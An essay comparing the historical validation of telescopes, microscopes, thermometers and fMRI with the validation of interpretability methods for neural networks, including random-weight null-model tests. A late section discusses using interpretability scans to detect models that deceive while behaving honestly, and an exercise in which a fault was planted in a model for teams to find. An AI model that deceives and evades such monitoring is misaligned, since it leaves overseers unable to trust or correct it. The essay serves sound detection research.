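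Galileo's records of Jupiter's moons were his best evidence that the moons were real, because it was hard to see how lenses could make dots that moved back and forth along a line. Early telescopes had a narrow field of view and produced blurs, coloured fringes and double images, so someone who looked for only a few minutes could reasonably suppose that the lenses had made the dots. Luca Valerio, a mathematician in Rome, argued in 1611 that the same telescope, pointed in the same way at the same planet, is an unchanging cause, so it could not put three dots to the west on one evening and arrange them quite differently on another. Galileo jokingly promised 10,000 scudi to anyone who could build a telescope that showed satellites around one planet but not around others. This was in effect a control experiment, since lenses that produced Jupiter's moons should produce moons around other planets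 too.

Martin Horky, an assistant to the Bologna astronomer Giovanni Magini, looked through Galileo's telescope on two nights in April 1610. He wrote to Kepler that it worked wonderfully on earthly objects but badly on the sky, where it made single stars look double. This distinction was reasonable because, as the textbook chapter *Galileo and the Telescope* explains, people could go and touch an object on earth after viewing it through a telescope, but nobody could do that with a planet. The telescope also behaved inconsistently on the sky, enlarging the moon and the planets but making the stars look smaller, like points.

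Galileo could not correctly explain everything he saw through the telescope. Opinionated History of Mathematics' *The telescope*, a podcast episode openly hostile to him, points out that he was wrong about why the stars did not look larger through it. A correct explanation appeared only in 1665. He also had to explain why the moon's edge looked perfectly smooth if mountains covered its surface, and he wrongly answered that a lunar atmosphere blurred the edge. Astronomers therefore accepted the moons of Jupiter before anyone fully understood the telescope.

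Horky's own notes supported Galileo. He recorded two small spots near Jupiter on 24 April and four on 25 April, and Biagioli finds exactly the same arrangements in Galileo's log for those nights. According to IMSS's *Martin Horky*, a museum biography, Horky and Magini believed the moons were an optical illusion. The match is more convincing because Horky had no wish to see the spots where Galileo saw them.

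Galileo complained to Kepler in August 1610 that many people in five Italian cities had seen Jupiter's moons but remained undecided. Most of them, he wrote, could not even recognise Jupiter or Mars as a planet. Famous Trials, a website of historical documents, reproduces the letter.

### Confirmation by Kepler and the Jesuits

Galileo did little to help other astronomers repeat his observations. Biagioli argues that Galileo expected them to succeed and feared that they would then make the next discoveries before him. Galileo's book warned readers that they needed a telescope that magnified about twenty times, but it didn't give the dimensions of his lenses or mention the ring he used to cover their irregular edges. He sent telescopes to princes and cardinals, who would not compete with him, and put off Kepler when he asked for one. Kepler saw Jupiter's moons around the end of August 1610,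 through a telescope that Galileo had sent to the Elector of Cologne.

A Venetian merchant, Antonio Santini, had already seen Jupiter's moons in May with a telescope he built himself. Biagioli dates the end of the debate to a later confirmation by the Jesuit mathematicians of the Collegio Romano under Christoph Clavius. They used telescopes from Santini or ones that a student of Clavius had made. After several nights of observing in November, Clavius was still unsure whether the dots they saw were planets. The Jesuits kept daily records for about two weeks and watched the dots change position around Jupiter. On 17 December Clavius wrote to Galileo that the dots were not fixed stars.

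The Jesuits' agreement was strong evidence because they used different telescopes from Galileo's and did not share his belief in a moving earth. They also had a reason to hold back. *I Am Now the Starry Messenger*, a study of their response, finds evidence that strict rules for keeping the order united constrained them. But their telescopes worked on the same principle as his, so a fault common to all telescopes could have misled everyone. The regular motion of the dots was better evidence against such a fault than agreement among more observers would have been.

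People could accept Jupiter's moons without accepting Galileo's other claims. Galileo argued that our moon's surface was uneven because he had watched bright points appear in its dark part, grow over two or three hours and join the lit part, as mountain tops on earth catch the light at sunrise. Clavius long resisted this idea, even while the Collegio Romano was honouring Galileo, according to the Edward Worth Library's *Galileo and the Telescope*. Spiller (2009), in *Reading through Galileo's telescope*, reports that Julius Caesar Lagalla, who attended a demonstration near Rome in 1611, was similarly enthusiastic about the telescope but disputed that it could show objects on the moon accurately.

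Such caution was sometimes justified. Galileo saw Saturn's ring through his telescope but mistook it for two companions, one on each side of the planet. Nobody recognized it as a ring until Christiaan Huygens did in the 1650s.

### The dispute over telescopic sights

By the 1670s astronomers no longer doubted that telescopes showed real things, but they disagreed about using them for measurement. Johannes Hevelius of Danzig had published detailed telescopic pictures of the moon, but he measured star positions by eye through open sights because he feared that lenses would introduce errors. In 1674 the English experimenter Robert Hooke attacked this practice. He argued that the naked eye cannot separate angles much smaller than one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree, so Hevelius's measurements could be no finer than that, and that telescopic sights would remove the limit.

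In 1679 Edmond Halley travelled to Danzig with an instrument that had telescopic sights. He and Hevelius spent several weeks measuring the same stars side by side. Halley found that Hevelius's repeated measurements agreed with one another far more closely than Hooke had thought possible, and gave Hevelius a written testimonial.

Both instruments could measure the same bright stars, so the older method could check the newer one, which it could not have done for Jupiter's moons. But the result did not settle which kind of sight was better. Hevelius was exceptionally skilled, so his success with open sights did not show that others would do as well with them. His consistent measurements could also still have been inaccurate, since an instrument with a fixed error gives the same wrong answer every time. Astronomers later adopted telescopic sights, and John Flamsteed used them at Greenwich to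 produce a more accurate star catalogue than Hevelius's.

### Leeuwenhoek's small animals

Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a Dutch cloth merchant, made his own lenses. He became the first person to observe bacteria, about a decade after Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of microscopic observations. The American Society for Microbiology's *Suddenly I See* recounts that he called the creatures he found in water "diertjes", or small animals. He described them in a letter to the Royal Society in London in October 1676.

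The Society's fellows could not simply follow his instructions. The philosopher Ian Hacking notes in *Microscopes* that Leeuwenhoek made a separate lens for each specimen and seems never to have taught anyone his technique. Hacking suspects that Leeuwenhoek's secret was a way of lighting the specimen rather than the lenses. Leeuwenhoek sent statements from eight local witnesses, including clergymen, but the fellows wanted to see for themselves. Hooke's first attempts failed, but in November 1677 he showed a group of fellows the animals in water in which he had steeped pepper. As with Jupiter's moons, motion helped to persuade people, because the way the specks swam convinced the fellows that they were alive.

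This replication confirmed one discovery but did not make the microscope reliable in general. A lens with a spherical surface focuses light from its edge and centre at different distances, which blurs each point of the specimen. Glass also bends blue light more than red, so a sharp red image may overlap a blurred blue one. In 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat, whom historians often call the founder of histology (the study of tissues), banned microscopes from his laboratory. He complained that people who observe in obscure conditions each see things in their own way. Hacking considers the ban perfectly sensible for its time.

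Hacking estimates that microscopes revealed few memorable facts before 1860. Biologists in the 1860s were still seriously debating whether certain globules were part of living tissue or artefacts of the instrument. The globules turned out to be artefacts. Hacking credits later progress more to aniline dyes, which made transparent cells visible, than to better lenses. Most of these dyes are poisonous, so biologists were now usually looking at dead cells, and some of what they saw may have been damage from the dye.

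### Hacking's arguments

Some philosophers doubted that microscopes show real objects. Under Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, people who accept a theory need to believe only what it implies about observable things. "Observable" here means perceptible without an instrument, so people can claim to see only an image through a microscope (Larraín 2024). Van Fraassen doubts telescopes less, because people could in principle travel to Jupiter and look at its moons, but could not shrink to the size of a paramecium, a single-celled organism, to look at it directly. He compares a microscope image to a tree's reflection in water, but Feser (2026) objects that the two differ in important ways.

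*Microscopes*, from Hacking's 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, shares much of its text with his earlier paper "Do We See Through a Microscope?" The chapter replies to van Fraassen by drawing on what biologists do in the laboratory, and its best-known argument concerns agreement between instruments that rely on different physics. Under a low-powered electron microscope, small dark dots called dense bodies appear in blood platelets, and they might be parts of the cell or artefacts. To find out, a biologist mounts slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and photographs them with the electron microscope, then treats the same slices with a fluorescent stain and photographs them with a light microscope. The letters help the biologist find the same piece of cell in both pictures. The dots appear in the same places, although one picture depends on electrons passing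 through the specimen and the other on light from the stain.

Hacking says it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if two unrelated processes repeatedly produced the same false pattern. Richard Skaer, who taught Hacking the technique, had expected to prove that dense bodies were artefacts, but five minutes after examining the finished pictures he knew he was wrong.

A rough calculation shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose a square contains five dots and the microscopes can distinguish 100 positions in it. There are about 75 million ways to choose five positions from 100, so a second microscope that produced five false dots at random would match the first about once in 75 million attempts. Agreement would be much weaker evidence if the microscopes could show only whether a square contained dots. The calculation also assumes that the two techniques share no source of error. Both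 pictures in Hacking's example came from the same slices, so damage from the slicing could have appeared in both. The comparison makes it very unlikely that either microscope created the dots, but biologists need other evidence to rule out damage during preparation.

Hacking's next argument is about the grid itself. Its makers draw a large grid in ink, with a letter in each square, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result. The finished disc is barely visible to the naked eye. Almost any kind of microscope shows the same letters that the makers drew. Hacking concludes that the microscope must be showing the grid accurately, because people made the grid to be that way. This answers van Fraassen well, since the makers shrink a visible object instead of having to shrink the observer, which is impossible.

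This argument is somewhat circular, because Hacking also writes that people know the shrinking process is reliable from checking its results with microscopes. He relies on the large number of instruments to escape the circularity, since a faulty process would have to produce something that a dozen unrelated kinds of microscope all happened to show as a perfect grid. The argument also has a narrower limit, because a microscope that shows metal bars correctly may still mislead people about a transparent living cell, which affects light differently.

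The remaining argument is that a biologist can intervene on a cell while watching it through the microscope. They can push a fine glass needle through the cell wall, turn a screw on a full-sized plunger and watch fluid ooze from the needle's tip into a chosen part of the cell. Hacking thinks people learn to see with a microscope by doing such things, much as divers learn to see under water by swimming around. The biologist knows when fluid should appear because they are turning the screw, so they can check the image against something they are doing outside the microscope.

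Theory matters much less in Hacking's account. No one understood how a microscope forms its image until Ernst Abbe explained it in 1873, yet people had rightly believed much of what they saw through earlier ones. Hacking also describes the field emission microscope, which seemed to show the ring shape of certain molecules. Physicists first thought the images were something like shadows and later decided they came from diffraction, the bending of waves around an object, but their confidence in the images did not change.

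Hacking regards none of this as conclusive. He adds that biologists rely on chemistry and on knowing what a structure does. In 1947 *Life* magazine published an electron micrograph as the first photograph of the gene. According to the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, the title made no sense because scientists did not yet know enough about what a gene was.

*Experience Generalized* (2025) agrees that microscopes reveal real structures but criticises Hacking for comparing them with ordinary sight, which is prone to illusions. It instead requires a continuous physical connection between the instrument and its target, and a way to separate real properties from artefacts. The instrument's output need not look like a picture. An early radar screen, for example, showed how far away an object was by the height of a blip. In ptychography, a microscope records overlapping views that look like useless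 blurs, and a computer reconstructs a clear image from them.

### Bechtel on new techniques in cell biology

The philosopher William Bechtel studied how biologists of the 1940s and 1950s decided whether to trust two new techniques, electron microscopy and cell fractionation. Fractionation breaks cells open and spins them in a centrifuge to separate their parts. Biologists only partly understood how either technique altered the cell. In *Discovering Cell Mechanisms* (2006) and earlier work, Bechtel argues that they judged a technique mainly by its results. They asked whether it produced definite, repeatable structures, whether these agreed with the results of other techniques, and whether they fitted a plausible theory of how the cell works.

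The Golgi apparatus, a structure that helps cells package proteins, shows why biologists needed more than one of these criteria. Camillo Golgi described it in 1898 after staining nerve cells with metal salts. The stain gave a definite pattern, but for decades some biologists suspected that the stain had created it. Most of these skeptics accepted the structure after electron micrographs in the 1950s showed a stack of membranes in the same part of the cell.

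Bechtel's criteria describe what biologists did, and each can mislead. A sharp, perfectly repeatable result can still be an artefact. Agreement between a new technique and an older one may be partly the biologists' own doing, if they adjusted the new one until it reproduced what the older one showed. Fit with theory is the riskiest criterion, because it favours results that researchers already expect. The biologists could partly offset these weaknesses by using all three criteria together, provided they had not adjusted the technique to satisfy them.

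Biologists still take time to adopt new microscopes. Nautilus reports that researchers developed the main methods of super-resolution microscopy, which shows finer detail than ordinary light microscopy, in the early 2000s. The methods have only recently become accessible enough for routine use in biology. The microscopist Lothar Schermelleh contrasts using them for discovery with using them "just for making nice images".

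### The thermometer

A thermometer has no image for anyone to inspect. It turns a quantity that people cannot see, temperature, into one that they can, such as the length of a column of mercury. Suppose its maker marks the length L₀ in melting ice and L₁₀₀ in boiling water, then divides the space between them evenly. The reading for any other length L is:

temperature = 100 × (L − L₀) / (L₁₀₀ − L₀)

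If a thermometer's liquid column is 20 mm long in ice and 220 mm long in boiling water, a length of 120 mm gives a reading of 50 degrees. This is correct only if the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree. To test that, the maker would have to know the true temperature at several points between 0 and 100 degrees, which is what the thermometer is supposed to measure.

The philosopher Hasok Chang analyses this circle in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). *The scaffolding problem in early stage science*, a short online essay, describes a general version. To check whether Y is a good guide to X, scientists need another guide, Z. If they already trust Z, they could use it instead of Y, and if they do not, they have to check Z as well. The essay suggests that scientists get around this by comparing several methods, none of which they fully trust.

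In practice, thermometers that matched at 0 and 100 but contained different liquids disagreed in between. Chang gives nineteenth-century figures in which the alcohol thermometer read about 44 and the water one about 26 when the mercury one read 50. At most one of them could be right, and a majority vote could not have shown which.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. If all thermometers of one type read the true temperature, they must agree with one another. Regnault therefore compared thermometers of the same type that differed in details that should not have mattered. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, because each glass expands differently. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different densities, so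 he chose air as his standard.

Chang calls this requirement comparability and admires it because it needs so few assumptions. But it can only rule thermometers out, since air thermometers that all had the same error would still have passed. Regnault could therefore conclude that some mercury thermometers were wrong without being able to prove that the air thermometers were right. Stronger grounds for trusting air thermometers came later, when William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) defined temperature in a way that did not depend on any particular substance, and he and James Joule measured how far real gases depart from ideal-gas behavior.

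In Chang's account, scientists started with an imperfect standard, their own sense of hot and cold. People could feel, for example, that boiling water is hotter than ice. Early instruments without a numerical scale broadly agreed with these sensations, so people had some reason to trust them. They could then use the instruments to find mistakes in the sensations. Someone who holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, feels two temperatures at once, while a thermometer gives one reading. People could accept the correction because the thermometer and the hand agreed in most other cases. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which scientists use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the original.

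### The microscope and the brain scan as models for interpretability

Interpretability researchers often compare their work to the use of these instruments. *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah and colleagues, likens the close study of neural networks to the moment when scientists began to examine living things through microscopes. It claims that features are the basic units of networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different models. It compares these claims to three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues called their own claims speculative.

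They also argued that claims about circuits should be falsifiable. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. This is a stricter form of Hacking's argument from intervention, because researchers must make a prediction before the experiment.

Comparing a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionary to a stronger microscope can mislead. Stronger magnification shows the same cell in more detail, but a larger dictionary may split a feature into several narrower ones, and it is not obvious which version the model uses. A feature's boundaries also depend partly on the settings of the method that found it, whereas people can see a cell's boundaries under many kinds of microscope.

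In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares interpretability with medical imaging. He hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers could then treat the model and scan it again, as a doctor does with a patient. Amodei expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years.

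Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one of its models, Claude 3 Sonnet. When its researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei likens this to zapping a precise part of someone's brain. The result is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes about, since an arbitrary disturbance would be very unlikely to make the model keep mentioning one particular bridge.

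Doctors trust medical scans in large part because they can check them by other means. Surgeons and pathologists can examine the tissue, and doctors can follow what happens to the patient. Where such checks are weaker, scans are easier to misread, as a well-known brain-imaging study showed by finding apparent activity in a dead salmon. To check scans of AI models, researchers would need models whose faults they knew by other means. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and other teams looked for it. Several teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but it does not show how often the tools would miss a fault that nobody had planted.

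Galileo had to show that four moons existed, and his argument held even if his telescope missed others. But a developer who wants to use a safety scan to rule out deception has to know what the scan can miss. Amodei estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million features would be at most about 3% of them.

### What carries over to neural networks

Most of the checks in these histories have a counterpart in interpretability:

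| Check | Earlier example | Counterpart for a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Change the target and watch the result | Injecting fluid into a cell | Editing activations or weights |
| Look where the effect should be absent | Galileo's challenge about other planets | Running the method on a network with random weights |
| Examine an object of known design | The metal grid | Testing the method on a network with a known mechanism |
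| Compare instruments of one type | Regnault's thermometers | Training the same kind of SAE several times |
| Compare instruments of different types | Electron and fluorescence microscopes | Comparing methods that make different assumptions |
| Compare with the unaided senses | Looking at nearby objects through a telescope | None for features |

Interpretability researchers can carry out the first two checks more thoroughly than earlier scientists could. An astronomer could not remove Jupiter to see whether the dots disappeared, but a researcher can copy a network and randomise its weights, or delete one component and rerun the same input with every other number unchanged. These experiments also take little enough computation to repeat thousands of times on a small model.

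A large edit can push a model's activations into a range that never occurs in normal use. The researcher is then observing a damaged model, much like a biologist looking at a cell poisoned by dye. An edit can also change the output as expected even though the researcher has misnamed the feature. For example, if amplifying a supposed "honesty" direction makes a model admit more mistakes, the direction might actually represent apology. The biologist who injected fluid with a needle had less trouble of this kind, because they knew the fluid, the needle and its position in advance.

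Agreement between different methods is weaker evidence in interpretability than in microscopy. Electron and fluorescence microscopes rely on largely different physics, but probes, SAEs and steering vectors usually use the same activations and treat features as directions. All three could therefore miss whatever a model stores in another form. Their agreement also tends to be coarse. Two methods that both find "sentiment" in a layer are like two microscopes that both show dots. The evidence is stronger if the methods pick out the same direction, rank the same thousand sentences in the same order and predict the same effects when researchers remove that direction.

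The largest difference, shown in the last row of the table, is that people could check early instruments against what they sensed unaided, whereas no one has ever seen a feature of a neural network without an interpretability method. Galileo's contemporaries could point a telescope at a distant building and then walk to it. Microscopists could start with an object visible to the naked eye and increase the magnification step by step, and people who used early thermometers could compare them with their own sense of hot and cold. They came to trust each instrument within the range they could check, then extended that trust beyond it.

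By the standard of *Experience Generalized*, people do not need an unaided view of a target if their instrument has a reliable connection to it. With a neural network the connection is excellent, and the difficulty is in working out what the resulting numbers mean. A computer reconstructs a ptychographic image from blurs, using well-tested optics that specify how an object produces them. Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, and researchers have much less evidence for this than physicists have for optics.

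The thermometer is therefore the closest of the three precedents. Physicists improved their idea of temperature and their thermometers together, and interpretability researchers are still working out what a feature is while they build tools to find features. They also have a rough standard to start from, the model's behaviour. In Amodei's example, a model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a circuit appears to lead from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then to "Austin". Researchers can test this reading by replacing the "Texas" feature with one for California and checking whether the answer becomes "Sacramento". If many such tests succeed, researchers have some reason to trust the method where the model's behaviour is less informative.

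Deception is a harder case because a deceptive model may behave exactly like an honest one. Amodei compares judging a model by its outward behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. If a method detects deception in a model that behaves well, the result conflicts with the behaviour, as the thermometer conflicted with the hand in lukewarm water. People trusted the thermometer over the hand because it had matched their senses in so many ordinary cases, and because they could show that how warm the water felt depended on where the hand had just been. An interpretability method would need a similar record on models that researchers know to be deceptive or honest, and researchers would need to explain why the behaviour is misleading in this case.

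Other people also have to be able to build that record. The Jesuits came to believe in Jupiter's moons after two weeks with telescopes that Galileo had not supplied. Outside researchers can do the same kind of work on models whose weights are public. If the weights are private, they depend on the developer for access, much as Kepler depended on Galileo.

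## Checking that a finding is not produced by the method itself

An artefact is a result that comes from the method or the data rather than from the thing under study. One way to catch artefacts is to run the method on something that cannot have the property it is meant to detect, such as the dead fish used in the best-known test of this kind. If the method finds the property anyway, its earlier findings are in doubt.

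### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, scanned a dead salmon's brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks called voxels. During the scan, they showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then tested each voxel for a difference between the photograph and rest periods. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 showed a significant difference, and several of these formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

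The researchers originally wanted an object with several kinds of tissue to test the scanner. According to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, they tried a pumpkin and a game hen before the salmon, and left the salmon data alone until one of them needed an absurd example for a data analysis seminar.

The researchers had counted a voxel as significant at p < 0.001, so a voxel with no real effect had a one in a thousand chance of passing. With 8,064 voxels, about eight should pass by luck. The 16 they found are not very surprising, because neighbouring voxels tend to have similar values and so false positives come in clumps. When they corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at much looser thresholds.

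Many neuroscientists were not making this correction. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues counted fMRI papers from 2008 in five journals and found that 60% to 75% had corrected for multiple comparisons, depending on the journal. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had. By 2017 the practice was close to universal. Yeung (2018), in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, found corrected results in 95.6% of 388 papers. The size of the improvement is uncertain because earlier surveys put the uncorrected share anywhere from 6% to 41%. The salmon study was also only one of several influences on the change.

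### Testing the correction itself

Corrections also rest on assumptions. Many neuroscientists look for clusters of active voxels instead of judging each voxel separately. They apply a threshold to every voxel, then test whether any group of adjacent voxels above it is larger than chance would produce. This test requires a mathematical model of how large clusters get by chance.

In *Cluster failure* (2016), Anders Eklund and two colleagues checked this model using real scans of resting people. They ran 3 million analyses on random groups of these scans, as if the people had been doing a task. Any effect they found was therefore false, and software set to a 5% error rate should have reported an effect in 5% of analyses. Tests of single voxels stayed below that rate, but tests of clusters exceeded it, reaching about 70% in the worst cases.

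*Cluster failure* also stated that its results questioned the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies, which led to headlines casting doubt on the whole field. One of its authors later explained that this was the total number of fMRI studies, as Discover's *Cluster Failure* reports. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Errata for Cluster failure*, changed the phrase to "a number of fMRI studies". A reply, *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, argued that the cluster tests fail only when researchers set the first threshold too loose, and that this was already well known. Yet Yeung found that 53% of the papers from 2017 that used cluster tests set a threshold looser than the recommended one or did not report it.

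A standard statistical correction removes the false positives in the salmon study. The faulty cluster tests were also meant to correct for false positives, and Eklund's team measured how often they failed by running them on real data that contained no effect. Interpretability researchers can test their own methods in a similar way.

### Running the test on a neural network

A network with random weights is the closest counterpart to a dead salmon. It has the same layers as the trained model and processes the same texts, but it has learned nothing. Such a comparison system, which lacks the mechanism in question, is a null model. The test has five steps:

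1. Choose a score for how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy on new texts.
2. Run the analysis on the trained model and record the score.
3. Copy the model and replace its weights with random numbers.
4. Repeat the whole analysis on the copy. This includes training any probe or SAE from scratch and selecting the best results in the same way.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new random weights, and count how many random networks score at least as high as the trained model.

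*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which proposes this as a standard test, converts the count into a p-value:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 out of 100 random networks match the trained model, p is (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

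Step 4 is easy to get wrong. If a researcher trains a probe on the trained model and then applies it to a random one, the probe will almost certainly fail because the random model's activations are arranged differently, so the failure is not evidence about the method. The researcher must train a new probe on the random model to give the method the same opportunity to find something there as it had in the trained model.

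### Saliency maps

Julius Adebayo and colleagues made this test well known in interpretability with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised the weights in the layers of image classifiers and compared the saliency maps before and after. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that maps could still look plausible after the weights had become random. Maps from plain gradients changed as they should, but those from a popular variant called guided backpropagation hardly changed.

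A saliency map that outlines a bird is weak evidence that the classifier was responding to the bird if the same outline appears for a classifier that has learned nothing about birds. In that case, the outline must come mainly from the edges in the photograph.

### Sparse autoencoders

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the test on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared the trained models with three kinds of random network. The first was the model before training. For the other two, they replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One of these kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model assigns to tokens before the first layer, and the other had random embeddings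 too.

They also included a control on which any method should have failed. They replaced every token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random numbers, so the same word had a different embedding each time it appeared.

The researchers trained each SAE on activations from 100 million tokens of text and sampled 100 of its features. A language model read the passages that activated a feature most strongly and wrote a description of it. It then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other passages had activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the control scored close to chance on these judgments, and the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The gap between the two was wider in the smallest models.

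The random networks' features help to explain this. Many of them responded to a single token, such as "papers" or "trainers", which made them easy to describe accurately. A random network still turns the same token into similar numbers each time, so an SAE can pick the token out. One feature from a fully randomised network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the name of a company. The language model described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, although the examples had only a string of letters in common.

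Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. They used entropy, which is zero if a feature responds to only one token and two bits if it responds equally to four. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if those layers held more abstract features, but stayed low in random networks. The usual score had not shown this difference. The researchers therefore claim only that a high average score is poor evidence that SAEs have found something of interest in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing of interest there.

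An SAE can correctly find a "papers" feature in a random network, because the network's activations do distinguish that token. But it would be wrong to conclude that the network learned the feature. Results also depend on the data. An earlier study that Heap and colleagues cite found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones.

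Researchers can also randomise the method instead of the model. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each dictionary entry is, and a decoder, which holds the entries' directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed one of these parts at random values and trained the rest on activations from a real model, Gemma-2-2B. In a looser version, they let the decoder's directions move only within a set distance of their random starting points. This version scored 0.88 on the quality of its feature descriptions, close to the 0.90 scored by fully trained SAEs.

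That comparison makes SAEs look worse than they are. The cosine similarity limit of 0.8 let each direction turn by about 37 degrees, which left a good deal of room for learning. The gaps were larger when the researchers froze the directions completely. On a test of changing one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without disturbing others, the frozen SAEs scored 0.57 to 0.62, against about 0.72 to 0.74 for fully trained ones.

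Another test was to identify a topic, such as the sentiment of a text, from the single most informative dictionary entry. At one sparsity setting, SAEs with frozen directions and SAEs with trained directions both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in a dictionary this large, with 73,728 entries, some will match any topic by chance. Picking the best entry creates the same problem as searching thousands of voxels.

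### Causal abstraction

Changing a model's activations and observing its answers gives stronger evidence than a probe, but these experiments can also produce artefacts. One approach, causal abstraction, tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. For example, a language model asked to complete "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" could use an algorithm that records whether the first or the second person is the giver, then names the other.

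To test whether the model works this way, researchers run it on two sentences with different givers. They copy the part of the activation that supposedly holds this record from one run to the other and check whether the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. Because the record may be spread over many neurons, researchers first train an alignment map, a reversible function that transforms the activation so that the record sits in its own set of numbers.

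Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, every network can match every algorithm for the same task. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the network solves the task and that its activations keep different inputs distinct. Their experiments dropped the first condition. On the task of naming the recipient, a powerful non-linear map reached 100% accuracy with Pythia models that had random weights. On a simpler task with two possible answers, accuracy was over 80% with a small random network.

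The random networks could not do either task, so the skill must have come from training the map. The network only had to produce a different activation for each input.

Simpler maps did much better on this check. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only when the language model had finished training, and small non-linear maps reached perfect accuracy only as training progressed. But a linear map, like an SAE, will miss anything the model does not store as directions, while a map powerful enough to find everything will also find things that are not there. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how powerful a map should be. In practice, researchers can limit its power by rejecting any map that also succeeds on random networks.

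### Six hundred correlations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a small experiment that copies the original mistake. The researchers took BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and randomised all its weights. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and averaged each layer's activations over each sentence. For every layer, they then calculated how strongly the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with the sentiment of the sentences. They deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, and many directions in the random network appeared to be related to sentiment.

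Suppose a researcher calculates 600 correlations with sentiment and accepts any with p below 0.05. If nothing is related to sentiment, about 600 × 0.05 = 30 correlations will still pass by chance. These could easily look convincing in a chart, especially if the researcher shows only the layers where they happen to cluster.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the new threshold is 0.05/600, or about 0.00008. The chance of even one false positive among the 600 tests is then at most 5%. With 300 sentences, a correlation must reach about 0.11 to pass the original threshold and about 0.23 to pass the corrected one, so the correction also misses real but weak effects. Some researchers prefer to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results that pass.

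A correction for multiple comparisons must count every test the researcher ran, including unreported ones. A study that searches 600 directions and presents three must correct for all 600.

A missing correction is only one way in which an explanation can go wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four types of failure:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on chance, for example on which texts the researchers used or on a missing correction.
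- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the model badly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** researchers measure one thing and draw a conclusion about another, as when a probe reads a property from a layer and they report that the model computes it.

The BERT experiment shows both estimation error and a mismatch. Standard statistics deals with the first, and null models help with the second.

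### When a correction does not help

A statistical correction removes findings that are due to luck, but not correlations that really exist in a random network. Suppose the word "wonderful" appears mostly in positive reviews. A random network gives this word its own embedding, and the later layers scramble the embedding without erasing it. The network's average activation on a review still depends on which words the review contains, so a probe can predict sentiment from it, much as it could from word counts. Collecting more reviews will only make the result more statistically significant.

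*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with three experiments, each comparing a trained model with 100 randomised ones. In the first, probes predicted sentiment from 1,000 film review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised networks. A researcher who compared them only with guessing would have reported a strong finding in every layer.

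BERT may still represent sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew in later layers and might have become significant with more sentences. Experiments that remove a direction and measure how the model's answers change, such as those by Tigges and colleagues, also provide evidence about whether the model uses that direction, which a probe's accuracy cannot show.

In the second experiment, probes identified parts of speech. Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than random networks, because a word's identity already reveals much about its part of speech.

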